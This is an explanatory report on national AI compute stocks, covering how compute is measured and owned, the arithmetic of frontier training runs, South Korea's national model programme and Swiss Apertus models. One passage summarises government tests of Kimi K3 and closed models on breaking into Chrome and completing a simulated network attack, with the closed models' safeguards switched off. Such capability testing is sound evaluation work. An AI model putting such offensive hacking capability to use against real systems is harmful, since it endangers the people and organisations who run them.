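# The strategic value of national computing power that cannot train frontier AI models

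## What a national compute stock is and what states want from it

A national compute stock is the specialised chips that a country can use to run or train artificial intelligence (AI). "Compute" means the capacity to do the calculations that AI models need. The chips are housed in data centres, which supply thousands of them with electricity, cooling and network links. The United States holds most of the world's compute, and China is a distant second. Almost all developers of frontier models (general-purpose models at or near the highest capability at the time) work in those two countries. Many other governments now buy AI chips or try to attract foreign companies that will install them. Most end up with middle-tier compute, which is enough to run or adapt strong models but not to train a new one that matches the frontier.

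### Models, chips and units

An AI model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, and a fixed procedure for combining them with an input such as a question. Training sets the weights by repeatedly feeding the model huge quantities of text, images or other data, measuring its errors and adjusting the weights slightly to reduce them. Inference means running the trained model to produce answers or actions, and it continues for as long as anyone uses the model.

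Anyone with a copy of a model's weights and enough hardware can run the model without asking its developer. Some developers publish their weights, and their models are called open-weight. Others keep their models closed, storing the weights on their own servers or those of cloud companies (firms that rent out computing over the internet) and selling access. A customer in Brazil who uses a closed American model sends each request out of the country. This requires no AI chips in Brazil, but the customer loses the service if the supplier cuts off access.

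Training and inference both consist of enormous numbers of simple arithmetic operations. Accelerators, such as Nvidia's GPUs and Google's TPUs, are chips that do many of these operations in parallel. One operation is a FLOP, short for "floating-point operation". The size of a training run is its total FLOP, while the speed of a chip is the number of FLOP it can do per second. A national compute stock is measured by the combined speed of its chips. Nvidia's H100, a widely used accelerator from 2022, can do about 2 × 10^15 low-precision operations per second at its peak, or about 1.7 × 10^20 in a day.

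Accelerators differ greatly in speed, so the number of chips is a poor measure of computing power. The research group Epoch AI converts chip counts into H100-equivalents by dividing a chip's peak number of 8-bit operations per second by the H100's and multiplying the result by the number of chips. Google's seventh-generation TPU can do about 2.3 times as many of these operations per second as an H100, so a million of them count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents.

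The H100-equivalent is a convenient unit, but it measures only peak arithmetic. Inference also depends on memory and on how fast data moves between chips. Epoch AI's *AI chips* estimates that the world's 8-bit compute grew by a factor of 2.6 in a year, while the world's capacity to run AI agents (models that work through long tasks on their own) grew by a factor of 4.6. Two countries with the same total in H100-equivalents could therefore serve quite different numbers of users, depending on how new their chips are.

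### Whose chips?

The term "national compute" covers four different things: the chips located in a country, the chips its firms own, the chips its government owns or has reserved, and the chips under its legal authority.

Suppose an American cloud company runs a data centre near Manchester with 20,000 accelerators, and the British government has paid in advance for guaranteed use of 1,000 of them. Britain has 20,000 accelerators if they are counted by location, 1,000 if counted by government reservation, and none if counted by corporate or government ownership.

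Legally, several states can have a claim over the same data centre. Britain has jurisdiction because the building stands on its soil, and the United States can claim it because the operator has its headquarters there. If a German hospital stores patient records on the site, Germany may have a claim as well. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (2025), a review of 775 data centres outside the United States, describes this overlap between the host state, the operator's home state and the state of the users. American rules also apply abroad through controls on the technology itself. In November 2026, Washington announced export controls along with a rule on remote access. *The Gulf Is America's Next AI Security Test* (Dent, 2026) calls the controls the most serious effort yet to close the loopholes.

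Officials tend to use the word "sovereign" without making these distinctions. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) records two usages in European debate. In the first, a capability only has to be located in the country. In the second, a domestic company or other domestic group must also own it. The Manchester site is sovereign only in the first sense. *The Environmental Cost of Digital Sovereignty* (2026) defines sovereignty more demandingly, as a state's ability to govern its important AI systems under its own law and keep enough operational control over data, compute, models and safety. It treats sovereignty as a matter of degree, from full domestic control to managed dependence on foreign providers.

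Throughout the AI supply chain, the country where an activity takes place can differ from the country where the company behind it is headquartered. *AI supply chain country report* (Liu and Turobov, 2026) maps the positions that countries occupy in the chain, from materials to finished models. It links companies headquartered in Switzerland to nine positions, but activity on Swiss territory to only one. Vietnam has one position through its companies and four through activity on its territory. Liu and Turobov caution that neither kind of link proves government control. This caution is especially relevant to data centres, where the chip owner, the firm running the model and the customer are often three different parties in three countries.

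### Who holds the world's compute

The most often quoted figure, that the United States has about three quarters of the world's AI compute, comes from a sample of known GPU clusters. In May 2025 Epoch AI found that the United States had about three quarters of the performance of the clusters in its database, and China had 15 percent. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), which introduced the database, estimated that it covered 10 to 20 percent of the world's AI supercomputer performance and was probably representative. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) uses the same American share for 2025 and puts the European Union below 5 percent.

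Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, published in October 2026, gives a better count by location. It uses customs records and domestic production data to estimate that 72 percent of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, including the chips that China makes itself. This method works because almost all advanced AI chips pass through Taiwan for packaging, as 何's news report *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (2026) explains. The same report puts the American share of new compute at 78 percent for the first half of 2026, so the concentration is growing.

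EPIC and IDEAS Research Institute's *AI Competitiveness Tracker* (2026) is the most convenient source for countries with smaller stocks, and its American and Chinese shares match Epoch's. It estimates the American stock at 58,000 H100-equivalents per million inhabitants, or about 20 million for a population of some 340 million. Given the American share, this implies a world total of roughly 27 million. The right-hand column below applies each country's share to that total, so its figures are equally rough.

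| Place | Share of world AI compute, 2026 | Approximate H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 72% | 20 million |
| China | 9.9% | 2.7 million |
| European Union (27 states) | 5.1% | 1.4 million |
| Japan | 1.6% | 430,000 |
| United Kingdom | 1.2% | 320,000 |
| South Korea | 0.4% | 110,000 |
| Singapore | 0.2% | 50,000 |
| Rest of the world | 9.6% | 2.6 million |

These shares measure computing power, not numbers of chips, although the tracker's heading describes every hundred AI chips in the world, of which "72 are American". If the shares rest on customs data, as the match with Epoch suggests, "American" describes where the chips went, not who owns them.

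Compute can also be counted by owner rather than by location. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) assigns chips to companies using sales figures, company disclosures and analysts' estimates. By its count, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. These five are the "hyperscalers", the companies that build data centres on the largest scale. Google alone held about 5 million H100-equivalents, a quarter of the world total at the time and more than three times what the whole European Union hosts now. The American share by location and the five firms' share by ownership are both near 72 percent, but this is a coincidence, since other American companies own chips too and the hyperscalers have built many of their data centres abroad.

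A chip's owner is not always its user. Epoch AI credits rented chips to the cloud company that owns them, so OpenAI and Anthropic, which rent nearly all their compute, hardly appear among the owners. A separate count of users, which began with Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), covers five frontier developers and no governments. Chips owned by a government outside China would fall into the "Other" category of the ownership data, and chips it has reserved would be listed under the cloud company. Neither dataset therefore shows how much compute a particular government owns or has reserved, which a defence ministry would want to know about its neighbours.

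The choice of measure matters most visibly for China, whose share ranges from 5 to 18 percent, and these figures could all be correct. Epoch AI gives Chinese companies just over 5 percent of compute by ownership at the end of 2025, excluding smuggled chips and computing that Chinese firms rent abroad. China's share is 10 percent by location and was 15 percent in the sample of known clusters. By number of chips it is 18 percent, according to 何, because China relies on slower chips. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario project on Europe's future with AI, puts the share at 11.5 percent by electrical power, a measure that raises the share of a country whose chips do less work per watt.

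Smuggling accounts for some of the spread. Epoch AI estimates that 290,000 to 1.6 million H100-equivalents had reached China illegally by the end of 2025, with a median of 660,000. Adding the median to the ownership count would raise China's share from about 5 to about 8 percent. Customs data reveal smuggling only by accident. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of corresponding exports.

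For a middle power (a state with real economic or diplomatic weight that hosts no leading frontier developer), the errors can be as large as the figure itself. Phillips-Robins and colleagues name South Korea among the American allies with no major publicly known concentration of AI chips in operation. The tracker's 0.4 percent would still come to about 110,000 H100-equivalents, presumably spread over sites too small or too private to appear on a list of big clusters. Counts of data centres are a worse measure, because a site with a few racks of ordinary servers counts as much as a campus with 100,000 accelerators. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) attributes 5,427 data centres to the United States, more than ten times as many as any other country has.

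A country that buys AI chips once and then stops soon holds a much smaller share of the world's computing power for AI, because the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024, by Epoch AI's estimate. Europe 2031 projects that European AI data centres will grow from about 2 gigawatts at the end of 2026 to almost 21 in 2031, but Europe's share would still be slightly above 5 percent, roughly what it is today.

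### What a stock can be for

Governments mostly justify buying computing power by the danger of depending on someone else's. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* lists espionage, sabotage, price rises and political interference as the risks they fear from data centres that are abroad or foreign-owned. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* notes that India's data centre policy and the European Commission's AI Continent Action Plan both argue for domestic sites on such grounds. But a government cannot work out from these risks alone how many chips to buy, or what kind.

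*Datacenter Delusions*, a 2025 essay by the policy analyst Anton Leicht, sets out four thresholds that a country might try to cross for its own needs, and a fifth position beyond them.

Specialised inference is the most modest aim. The state has enough compute to run AI domestically for work that is too sensitive, too critical or too dependent on fast responses to send abroad, such as processing confidential records, managing a power grid or controlling fast factory machinery.

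Full domestic inference means having enough computing capacity at home to meet all of the country's demand for AI, from ministries to students. The argument for it is that a country cannot stockpile AI output as it does natural gas, so an interruption does immediate harm.

A state can use narrow training to make or adapt its own models for one domain, language or task. Leicht thinks this is useful mainly when outsiders should not learn how a model makes decisions, as in military systems, or when the training data are confidential.

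Frontier training means producing a new frontier model, including running the experiments that precede the final training run. It requires scarce talent as well as vast compute, and Leicht doubts that the middle powers now building data centres are seriously attempting it.

The exporter has more compute than it needs and sells the surplus. Leicht compares this to being a major oil producer, which in the 2010s meant producing about 5 percent of world output. In 2025, Leicht thought the United Arab Emirates might just reach this position.

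The first four do not strictly run from least to most compute. Leicht points out that narrow training may take more or less compute than full domestic inference, depending on how cheap inference becomes and which models an economy ends up using. The four also differ in the hardware and security they need. A specialised training run may work best on a few of the newest chips, while older chips can handle much everyday inference. A site that will hold military data or the weights of a closed frontier model needs protection against spies, but one that serves an open-weight model to schools can do without most of that protection. This is why Leicht criticises governments that buy chips before deciding what to use them for.

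Each aim also requires a different one of the four kinds of possession. To keep a power grid running through a diplomatic quarrel, a state needs chips on its own soil that no foreign operator can switch off, and a few thousand might be enough. An exporter needs the right to choose its customers. If an American company owns the chips and chooses who rents them, the host state earns taxes and fees but has little to sell. Full domestic inference is less clear-cut, because foreign-owned data centres in the country serve local users well in ordinary times, and ownership matters only when something goes wrong.

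### Capability, autonomy and influence

A state can gain capability, autonomy and influence from a compute stock. Capability is being able to do more, such as translating court records, screening drug candidates or searching satellite images. Autonomy is being harder to coerce, because less stops working when a supplier withdraws. Influence is being able to change what others do.

Capability is the easiest to demonstrate, since observers can check what the chips are running. But it should be judged against what the state could have done without the domestic stock. If its hospitals could have rented the same model from a data centre in Virginia at a lower price, the stock has added little capability, however heavily it is used.

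A compute stock adds autonomy only if the state would fare better in a cut-off with it than without it. A health service that runs an American model on American-owned chips near Manchester has gained capability but perhaps no autonomy, because the same supplier could withdraw the model and the chips. Ageing accelerators in a government building, loaded with an open-weight model that is a year behind the best, add almost nothing on a normal day but may keep the emergency services' software working during a cut-off. How heavily a stock is used is therefore poor evidence of how much autonomy it provides.

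A compute stock gives a state influence only if it changes how another party behaves. A state can have influence without the other two benefits. Influence depends on the other party's alternatives, which an inventory of chips doesn't record. Britain could have influence through the Manchester data centre without running any programs there, if the American owner had nowhere else to put its machines and feared losing the site. Britain would have none if the owner could move the work to Texas over a weekend, even with the same building and the same 20,000 accelerators.

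Advocates of large national build-outs often move from one kind of advantage to another without distinguishing them. Europe 2031 writes that the amount of compute a continent controls increasingly determines its ability to build and deploy advanced AI, capture the economic gains and "maintain geopolitical leverage", and that foreign governments and companies "will think twice" about cutting off a continent that owns a meaningful share. The first claim is mostly about capability and can be tested with the arithmetic of training and inference. The second is about deterrence, and testing it requires evidence of what suppliers did when they had a reason to restrict access and the other side had its own chips, which capacity figures cannot provide. Phillips-Robins and colleagues make a similar leap when they write that the countries that host the build-out will shape who controls AI and what values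 it contains. Hosting may give a government some say over a site, but the Manchester example suggests that it need not give any say over the models inside it.

The three can also conflict. Leicht observes that even a country that serves all its own inference must keep importing new chips and models, and so regards the gain in sovereignty as marginal. A large order of American accelerators may be the quickest way for a middle power to add capability, but it also makes hospitals, banks and ministries dependent on hardware whose replacement parts come from one country, and gives that country another supply it can threaten to withhold.

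## Frontier training and why most national stocks fall short of it

Whether a country can train a frontier model depends first on how many operations the training run takes and how many the country's chips can do in the few months before the model would be out of date. A few published figures are enough to estimate both. South Korea is the best example because its government backs several companies that train large models from scratch, and the companies publish their data, test scores and often their chip counts.

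### Estimating the size of a training run

Language models read text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. For each token in the training data, the model's prediction takes about two operations per weight, or parameter (a multiplication and an addition), and the adjustment of the weights takes about four more. This gives the standard estimate:

training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

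Active parameters are the ones the model uses for a given token. Many large models are now mixtures of experts, which contain many sub-networks and send each token through only a few of them. A.X K1, a model from the Korean mobile operator SK Telecom, has 519 billion parameters but uses only 33 billion for each token. The *A.X K1 Technical Report* (2026) puts the training data at about 10 trillion tokens, so the formula gives 6 × 33 billion × 10 trillion, or about 2 × 10^24 FLOP.

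The hardware provides a check:

training compute ≈ chips × peak speed × utilisation × time

Utilisation is the share of a chip's peak speed that goes into useful work. SK Telecom used Nvidia's H200 for its training run. The H200 has more memory than the H100 but the same peak speed, about 10^15 operations per second in 16-bit arithmetic and twice that in 8-bit. SK Telecom's engineers measured 3.02 × 10^14 operations per second on each chip, a utilisation of 30 percent of the 16-bit peak or 15 percent of the 8-bit peak. The run began on 1,024 chips, grew to 1,536 after several days and lasted about 73 days. If all 1,536 had run at the measured speed throughout, they would have done about 2.9 × 10^24 operations.

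That is nearly 50% higher than the first estimate. The formula omits some work, such as comparing each token with the ones before it, and all lost time. The hardware estimate is too high because it applies the speed of a well-tuned test on 512 chips to all 73 days. At that speed, 2 × 10^24 operations would have taken only 49 days. The other 24 days presumably went on the work that the formula omits, slower running before the tuning was finished, long documents and interruptions. SK Telecom's planning figure, 2.5 × 10^24, lies between the two estimates. The company based it on 1,024 chips running faster than they actually did, so it added 512 more.

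### What Korea's programme produced

SK Telecom compared A.X K1 with two Chinese open-weight models and with no closed American one.

| Test | A.X K1 | DeepSeek-V3.1 | GLM-4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (AIME25) | 89.8 | 88.4 | 86.0 |
| General knowledge in Korean (KMMLU) | 80.2 | 76.5 | 79.9 |
| Korean linguistics (KoBALT) | 48.8 | 59.7 | 59.2 |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond) | 74.0 | 77.9 | 78.0 |
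| Reasoning over long documents (AA-LCR) | 36.0 | 53.3 | 54.3 |
| Very hard expert questions (Humanity's Last Exam) | 8.6 | 13.0 | 13.3 |

A.X K1 was slightly ahead of the two Chinese models in mathematics, had mixed results against them in Korean and was well behind them on long documents. Both Chinese models trailed the best closed models of the time, so A.X K1 was further from the frontier than it appears in the table.

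The South Korean government had hoped for more when it launched its national AI foundation model project in June 2025. The project had five teams and a target of at least 95 percent of the performance of the leading frontier models, according to Nam (2026) in *Korea's national AI model project adrift as government questions own blueprint*. SK Telecom procured the chips for A.X K1 itself rather than drawing on a public stock, according to *The Rise of Sovereign AI*, an index kept by the think tank Center for a New American Security.

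In January 2026 the ministry in charge eliminated two teams. It then added a start-up, Motif Technologies, through an additional selection, but eliminated it in August. Motif's model had the best benchmark results of the four remaining, and Lee (2026), in *LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage survive next cut*, reports that it ranked tenth in the world on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, higher than any other model from outside the United States and China. Benchmarks counted for only 40 of the 100 points, and expert and user assessments made up the rest. 최, 안 and 서 (2026), in *과기정통부, 독파모 세부점수 공개…SKT 1위·업스테이지 순*, give the totals as 70.6 for SK Telecom, 69.9 for Upstage, 69.0 for LG AI Research and 65.8 for Motif. The programme was set up to approach the frontier, but it dropped the model that came closest because other models were easier to put to use.

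By then officials doubted that the programme could reach its target. They said that competition had entered a different phase in April 2026, when Anthropic previewed Claude Mythos. Vice minister Ryu Je-myung told 안 (2026), in *류제명 2차관 "독파모 계속될 것⋯프론티어AI도 새롭게 추진" [일문일답]* that support of about 1,000 GPUs per company was too little to keep up with frontier models. He called parity with the richest American companies an unrealistic goal and set the best Chinese open models as the target instead. The lawmaker Han Dong-hoon was not persuaded by the explanation that the field had changed, because American and Chinese models were already advancing when the project began.

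The government now plans a separate frontier project with 4.7 trillion won ($3.5 billion) of public equity, which private investors must match. *Korea to launch $3.5 bil. frontier AI project next year* (Nam, 2026) breaks the sum down into 3.9 trillion won for 10,000 of Nvidia's Vera Rubin GPUs and 800 billion won for training data. The older competition continues but shifts towards models for particular industries. Its two finalists can join the frontier project or carry on alone.

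None of this is settled yet. The money is part of the 2027 budget plan that Stan (2026) describes in *‘We will invest 21.3 trillion won’*. The ministry plans to invite applications as soon as parliament passes the budget and to choose the recipients around February 2027, according to 이 (2026), in *정부, 4.7조 '프론티어 AI' 12월 공모…내년 2월 출자 대상 뽑는다*. Choi Kyoung-jin of Gachon University, quoted by Lee (2026), in *[COVER STORY] Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project*, wants the government to define its goal first, because "today's frontier and next year's frontier are different".

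### A larger public machine against the frontier clusters

A.X K1 needed only about 1,500 chips, and some governments have far more. A public machine with 24,000 H100-class accelerators, roughly the size of Germany's JUPITER supercomputer, would need about 120 days for a run of 10^26 FLOP. This assumes that each chip does 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second, or 40 percent of its 16-bit peak. At the speed SK Telecom measured, the run would take about 160 days. It would be 35 to 50 times the size of A.X K1's.

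It would still be small compared with what the leading developers can do. Public data on the size of individual closed training runs have been scarce since early 2025, so the developers' chip stocks are a better guide. The company figures below come from Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). The Korean figure assumes that one Vera Rubin GPU is equivalent to about nine H100s, based on its 8-bit speed.

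| Stock | H100-equivalents | Time for 10^26 FLOP at the same utilisation |
|---|---|---|
| Public machine | 24,000 | 120 days |
| Korea's planned 10,000 Vera Rubin GPUs | about 90,000 | 32 days |
| Colossus 1, built by xAI and rented to Anthropic | 300,000 | 10 days |
| Project Rainier, built by Amazon and used by Anthropic | 500,000 | 6 days |
| Colossus 2, xAI's planned expansion | 1.4 million | 2 days |
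| OpenAI, all sites at the end of 2025 | 1.7 million | under 2 days |

These times are lower limits, since no developer gives its whole stock to one run and utilisation tends to fall as clusters grow. But even large errors in these estimates would not close the gap. If Anthropic had used all of Project Rainier for a single 120-day run, it could have performed about 2 × 10^27 FLOP, roughly twenty times what the public machine could do in the same period.

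Sources disagree about the size of Colossus 2. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) puts it at about 550,000 current-generation accelerators, while Epoch AI counts about 550,000 H100-equivalents for Colossus 1 and 2 together at the end of 2025. The sources may be using different units and dates, because 550,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips would equal roughly 1.3 million H100-equivalents, close to the planned size.

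National totals exceed the capacity of the public machine, but they overstate what a country could use for frontier training. Britain has an estimated 320,000 H100-equivalents, about as many as Colossus 1, but they are spread over many sites and owners. A large training run needs chips connected by very fast links and a single operator who can commit them all for months. The European Union plans to build at closer to the necessary scale, with four or five "gigafactories" of about 100,000 processors each. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that a cluster that size would cost three to five billion dollars to build and need 130 to 180 megawatts of power.

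A machine that is not expanded also falls behind quickly. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had about 100,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2023, 400,000 at the end of 2024 and 1.7 million at the end of 2025. The 24,000-chip machine would have equalled about a quarter of OpenAI's stock at the end of 2023, 6 percent a year later and 1.4 percent at the end of 2025.

### Why the final run is only part of the cost

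A government with enough chips for one frontier-sized training run would still have to work out what to run. Before training A.X K1, SK Telecom's engineers ran trials on a model with 20 billion parameters. They tested a way of handling long texts that needs less computation, which looked promising in small experiments but was unreliable when the work was spread over many chips. They also tried a different method of updating the weights, but dropped it because it slowed training. These were modest trials by a team that mostly followed published designs. A team that wants to match the frontier has to discover what its rivals have not published, so it will spend more computing power on failed experiments.

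Skilled staff are as hard to find as chips. In SK Telecom's first configuration, each H200 ran at only 95 trillion operations per second. Changing how the model was divided among the chips raised the speed to 261 trillion, and switching to 8-bit arithmetic and one further optimisation brought it to 302 trillion. Together these changes tripled the speed of the same hardware, and a less able team might have spent seven months on a ten-week run. Woodward and Rogoyski cite estimates that research staff account for a quarter to a half of the cost of developing a frontier model. The Korean science ministry's draft budget for 2027, set out by 서 (2026), in *[2027 예산안] 과기정통부 내년 AI에 9.4조 투입…'베라루빈' 1만장 확보에 3.85조*, allots 25 billion won to a programme for frontier AI talent, less than 1 percent of the sum for GPUs, although the participating companies will also pay their own researchers.

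Good data is expensive too. SK Telecom collected about 16.2 trillion tokens for A.X K2, its successor to A.X K1, and selected the 8.2 trillion it judged most useful (*A.X K2 Technical Report*, 2026). The Korean ministry expects to pay its 800 billion won, a fifth of the GPU budget, for only about 1 trillion tokens of high-quality data, a tenth of the volume that A.X K1 was trained on.

In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, a program or another model scores the attempts, and training strengthens whatever led to the good ones. The model has to generate every attempt before it can be scored, so this stage uses a lot of inference as well as training. An estimate based on the initial training data misses this work. SK Telecom used reinforcement learning only for instruction-following in A.X K1, but extended it to tool use and safety in A.X K2. Upstage took a different approach,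 training twelve specialist models and then distilling their skills into one, according to its *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026).

Climate scientists, physicists and drug researchers usually apply for time on a public machine too, and many of them have no alternative. To finish a 10^26 run in 120 days, the operator would have to turn all of them away during the run. If the project received a quarter of the machine, the run would take 480 days, and the model would be obsolete before it was finished.

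Even the richest companies divide their compute among many uses, though public figures give little detail. OpenAI's 1.7 million H100-equivalents cover research, training and inference, and Epoch AI does not break down the total. Epoch AI estimates that including the chips Microsoft uses to serve OpenAI's models to its own customers would add about 25 percent to that total. Google says that about half of its AI compute goes to its cloud business, which includes serving its Gemini models to companies. The rest is shared between its frontier developer, Google DeepMind, and internal uses such as recommending videos. At Meta, outside estimates for mid-2025 put frontier AI and recommendation systems at about half each.

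OpenAI's president has testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026. At that rate, the Korean government's $3.5 billion would cover less than four weeks, or just over seven with the matching private money. This slightly understates the value of Korea's spending, because Korea would own its chips and could use them for years. But a frontier developer needs money on this scale every year, and the amount rises each year.

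### Frontier runs grow while old capabilities get cheaper

According to Epoch AI, the compute used in the largest training runs has grown by a factor of four to five a year, although data on closed models are limited after early 2025. Woodward and Rogoyski cite figures showing that the cost of a frontier run has grown by a factor of about 3.5 a year since 2020, and projections that it will reach one to three billion dollars per model in late 2027.

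Meanwhile, reaching any fixed level of performance gets cheaper. Woodward and Rogoyski cite a 2024 estimate that better methods halve the compute needed roughly every eight months, and chips are improving too. They conclude that by 2026 a developer could spend less than ten million dollars to reproduce a model that had cost tens of millions to train three years earlier.

Together, the two trends show how far behind a smaller stock leaves its owner. Halving every eight months means a fall by a factor of about 2.8 a year. The frontier run of a year ago was about 4.5 times smaller than today's, and with today's methods it would take 2.8 times less compute again. Each year of age therefore cuts the compute required by a factor of about 13. If a state's largest possible run is R times smaller than the current frontier run, its lag in years is

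lag ≈ ln R ÷ ln 13

The lag is about 1.2 years for R = 20, as in the comparison between the public machine and Project Rainier, 1.8 years for R = 100, and 2.7 years for R = 1,000. These lags are surprisingly short for such large gaps in hardware, and they are the best argument for training on a middle-tier stock.

The lag grows, though, if the state buys its chips once and the frontier keeps growing by a factor of 4.5 a year. R then grows at the same rate, and the state falls about seven months further behind every year. To hold its position, it would have to multiply its own stock by 4.5 every year or pool its chips with other countries.

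The calculation is rough and probably makes the state's position look better than it is. It assumes that the newest methods reach everyone at once, but the leading closed developers keep many of their methods secret. It also assumes that the state's engineers are as good as those developers' engineers, and that methods improve as fast for AI agents as they did for the older language models used to estimate the eight-month figure.

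SK Telecom's second model, A.X K2, performed better than its first, A.X K1, with less training compute. The company trained A.X K2 for about 70 days on 512 of Nvidia's newer B200 chips, a third of the number of chips it had used for A.X K1. Both models have 33 billion active parameters, but A.X K2 was trained on fewer tokens, about 8.5 trillion, so the formula gives 1.7 × 10^24 FLOP, some 15 percent less than for A.X K1. 안 and 서 (2026) report in *'국가대표 AI' 2차 관문 넘은 LG·SKT·업스테이지 "실사용·기술 경쟁력 높일 것"* that its average score across 14 benchmarks was nevertheless 32.2 percentage points higher. Not all of this gain came from general efficiency, because SK Telecom had also added much more data on software and agent tasks, which several of the benchmarks test, and had generated some of the new data with stronger open models made by others.

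### Do efficient developers disprove the compute barrier?

The Chinese company DeepSeek is the usual counterexample. It became famous in early 2025 for V3, a model close to the best of its time. V3's final training run used about 2,000 export-grade Nvidia chips and, by the company's account, cost less than $6 million. Training its 37 billion active parameters on 14.8 trillion tokens took about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, which the 24,000-chip public machine could do in four days. The objection is that if this is enough, governments already have the chips they need and lack talent and nerve instead.

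DeepSeek's figure covered only the final run, not the earlier research and failed experiments. The larger problem with the objection is that Korea has more or less tried it. SK Telecom trained A.X K1 about a year after V3 with between 60 and 90 percent of the compute, using DeepSeek's published design for the attention mechanism and its software for communication between chips. The model was in the same class as DeepSeek's, slightly better at mathematics and worse at most other things, but the frontier had moved on by then. With a year of progress in methods to draw on, SK Telecom should have done better. A newcomer seems to need time to turn other people's discoveries into results, and A.X K2 suggests that it can then catch up quickly.

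Developers known for efficiency have also scaled up their models. DeepSeek-V3.1 has 685 billion total parameters, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion. Moonshot, another Chinese developer, released Kimi K3 in July 2026 with 2.8 trillion. Total parameters are a poor measure of training compute, but these companies would probably not build models this large if efficiency had removed the need for scale. Lim Woo-hyung, co-head of LG AI Research in Korea, likewise said in August that small models alone would not close the gap with the largest foreign developers.

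Kimi K3 also shows how large a gap efficiency can leave. British and American government testers compared its hacking skills with those of the leading closed models, in an assessment that Woodward and Rogoyski summarise. One test used 41 recent flaws in the software that runs web pages in Google's Chrome browser. The best closed models achieved the most serious kind of break-in on an average of 20 flaws, and Kimi K3 on none. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and the leading American models reached step 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the attack once in ten attempts, while the strongest closed models succeeded six or seven times. It was still well ahead of the previous best open model. The testers had switched off the closed models' safeguards, so ordinary customers would not get that performance, and the gap may be unusually wide in hacking.

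Efficient methods put strong models within reach of many more countries. In June 2026, CNAS counted 21 government-backed projects training models below the frontier from scratch, more than twice as many as at the end of 2024. Motif's tenth place in the world shows how high such a project can rank, and many of the others aim at a national language or a scientific field, where the distance to the frontier matters less. Efficient methods don't favour the smaller developer for long, though, because a rival with fifty times the compute can apply the same published methods to a larger run.

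These projects depend on leading developers' willingness to publish. A.X K2 takes its method for handling long texts from DeepSeek and much of its English training data from collections released by Nvidia. If Chinese developers kept their methods and weights to themselves, as the leading American ones mostly do, countries that train their own models would fall behind faster even with the same chips.

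## Narrow training: national, scientific and industrial models

Training is narrow if it aims to produce a model for one domain, language or task, whatever the size of the run. Runs range from an afternoon on a few chips to more computing than SK Telecom used for A.X K1. A middle-tier stock of computing power is big enough for almost all such work. It is less clear that the work needs a national stock, because the smallest runs fit on a few chips and the largest mostly use public data that could be processed anywhere.

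### Three methods and what each takes

Developers train a language model in stages. The first and by far the largest is pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next token across trillions of tokens. Shorter stages then teach it to follow instructions and solve problems. A state that wants a narrow model can adapt someone else's finished model, continue pretraining an existing one, or train one from scratch.

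Fine-tuning is the method that needs the least computing power. The developer adjusts an open-weight model's weights using examples of the work it should do. EPFL's *Apertus powers in-house AI translation for Ticino* (2026) describes a fine-tuned model that the Swiss canton of Ticino uses to translate confidential documents. A local company, Artificialy, started from the smaller, 8-billion-parameter version of Switzerland's national model, Apertus. It trained the model on a series of increasingly well-curated translation datasets and finished with manually translated texts and human feedback. One pass over 100 million tokens would take 6 × 8 billion × 100 million operations, or about 5 × 10^18 FLOP. An H100 working at 40 percent of its peak does that in three to four hours. A small team can manage this, and will probably spend far longer preparing good examples than training the model.

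Continued pretraining resumes the first stage of training on new data, such as text in a national language. *Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) describes how a core team of 23 updated Apertus this way. They trained the larger, 70-billion-parameter version on another 2 trillion tokens of text, images and audio, which comes to about 8.4 × 10^23 FLOP. A government could do the same with a foreign open-weight model.

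Training from scratch takes the most computing power. Two Swiss federal universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, built the first Apertus models with the national supercomputing centre and released them in September 2025. *Apertus* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) estimates that the larger model took 6.74 × 10^24 FLOP, about three times as much as A.X K1. The main run used about 6 million GPU-hours. The team thinks a repeat would take 90 days on 4,096 GPUs, more than a third of those in the Alps supercomputer. The electricity alone cost over a million Swiss francs, according to *Compliant by design*, an article from SATW, the Swiss academy of engineering. Renting GPUs for the main run at an assumed $2 per GPU-hour would have cost about $12 million. The project had a core team of 17 and about 70 other contributors, some of whom worked on problems outside AI research, such as a faulty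 GPU driver and a Linux kernel bug that crashed the machines.

| Method | Example | Training compute | Time on 1,000 H100s at 40% of peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 8-billion-parameter Apertus, 100 million tokens | 5 × 10^18 FLOP | 12 seconds |
| Continued pretraining | Apertus 1.5, 70 billion parameters | 8.4 × 10^23 FLOP | 24 days |
| Training from scratch | Apertus 1.0, 70 billion parameters | 6.7 × 10^24 FLOP | 195 days |

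The fine-tuning row is an illustration, since the actual amount of computation depends on how many examples the developer has and how often it repeats them. Even if the job needed a thousand times as much computation as the row shows, it would take less than four hours on a thousand chips.

### What the language models achieved

In Artificialy's tests, the small Apertus scored 90 percent on translation before fine-tuning and 94 percent afterwards. Meta's Llama Scout scored 91.4 percent. The company was testing its own product, and it seems to have compared a fine-tuned model with one that had no such help. Without fine-tuning, the small Apertus was slightly behind. Still, 94 percent was enough for the canton, which began with about 100 employees who translate every day. Its migration office benefits most, because it handles personal documents in many languages, Ibrahim (2026) reports in *One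 year on, has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?*

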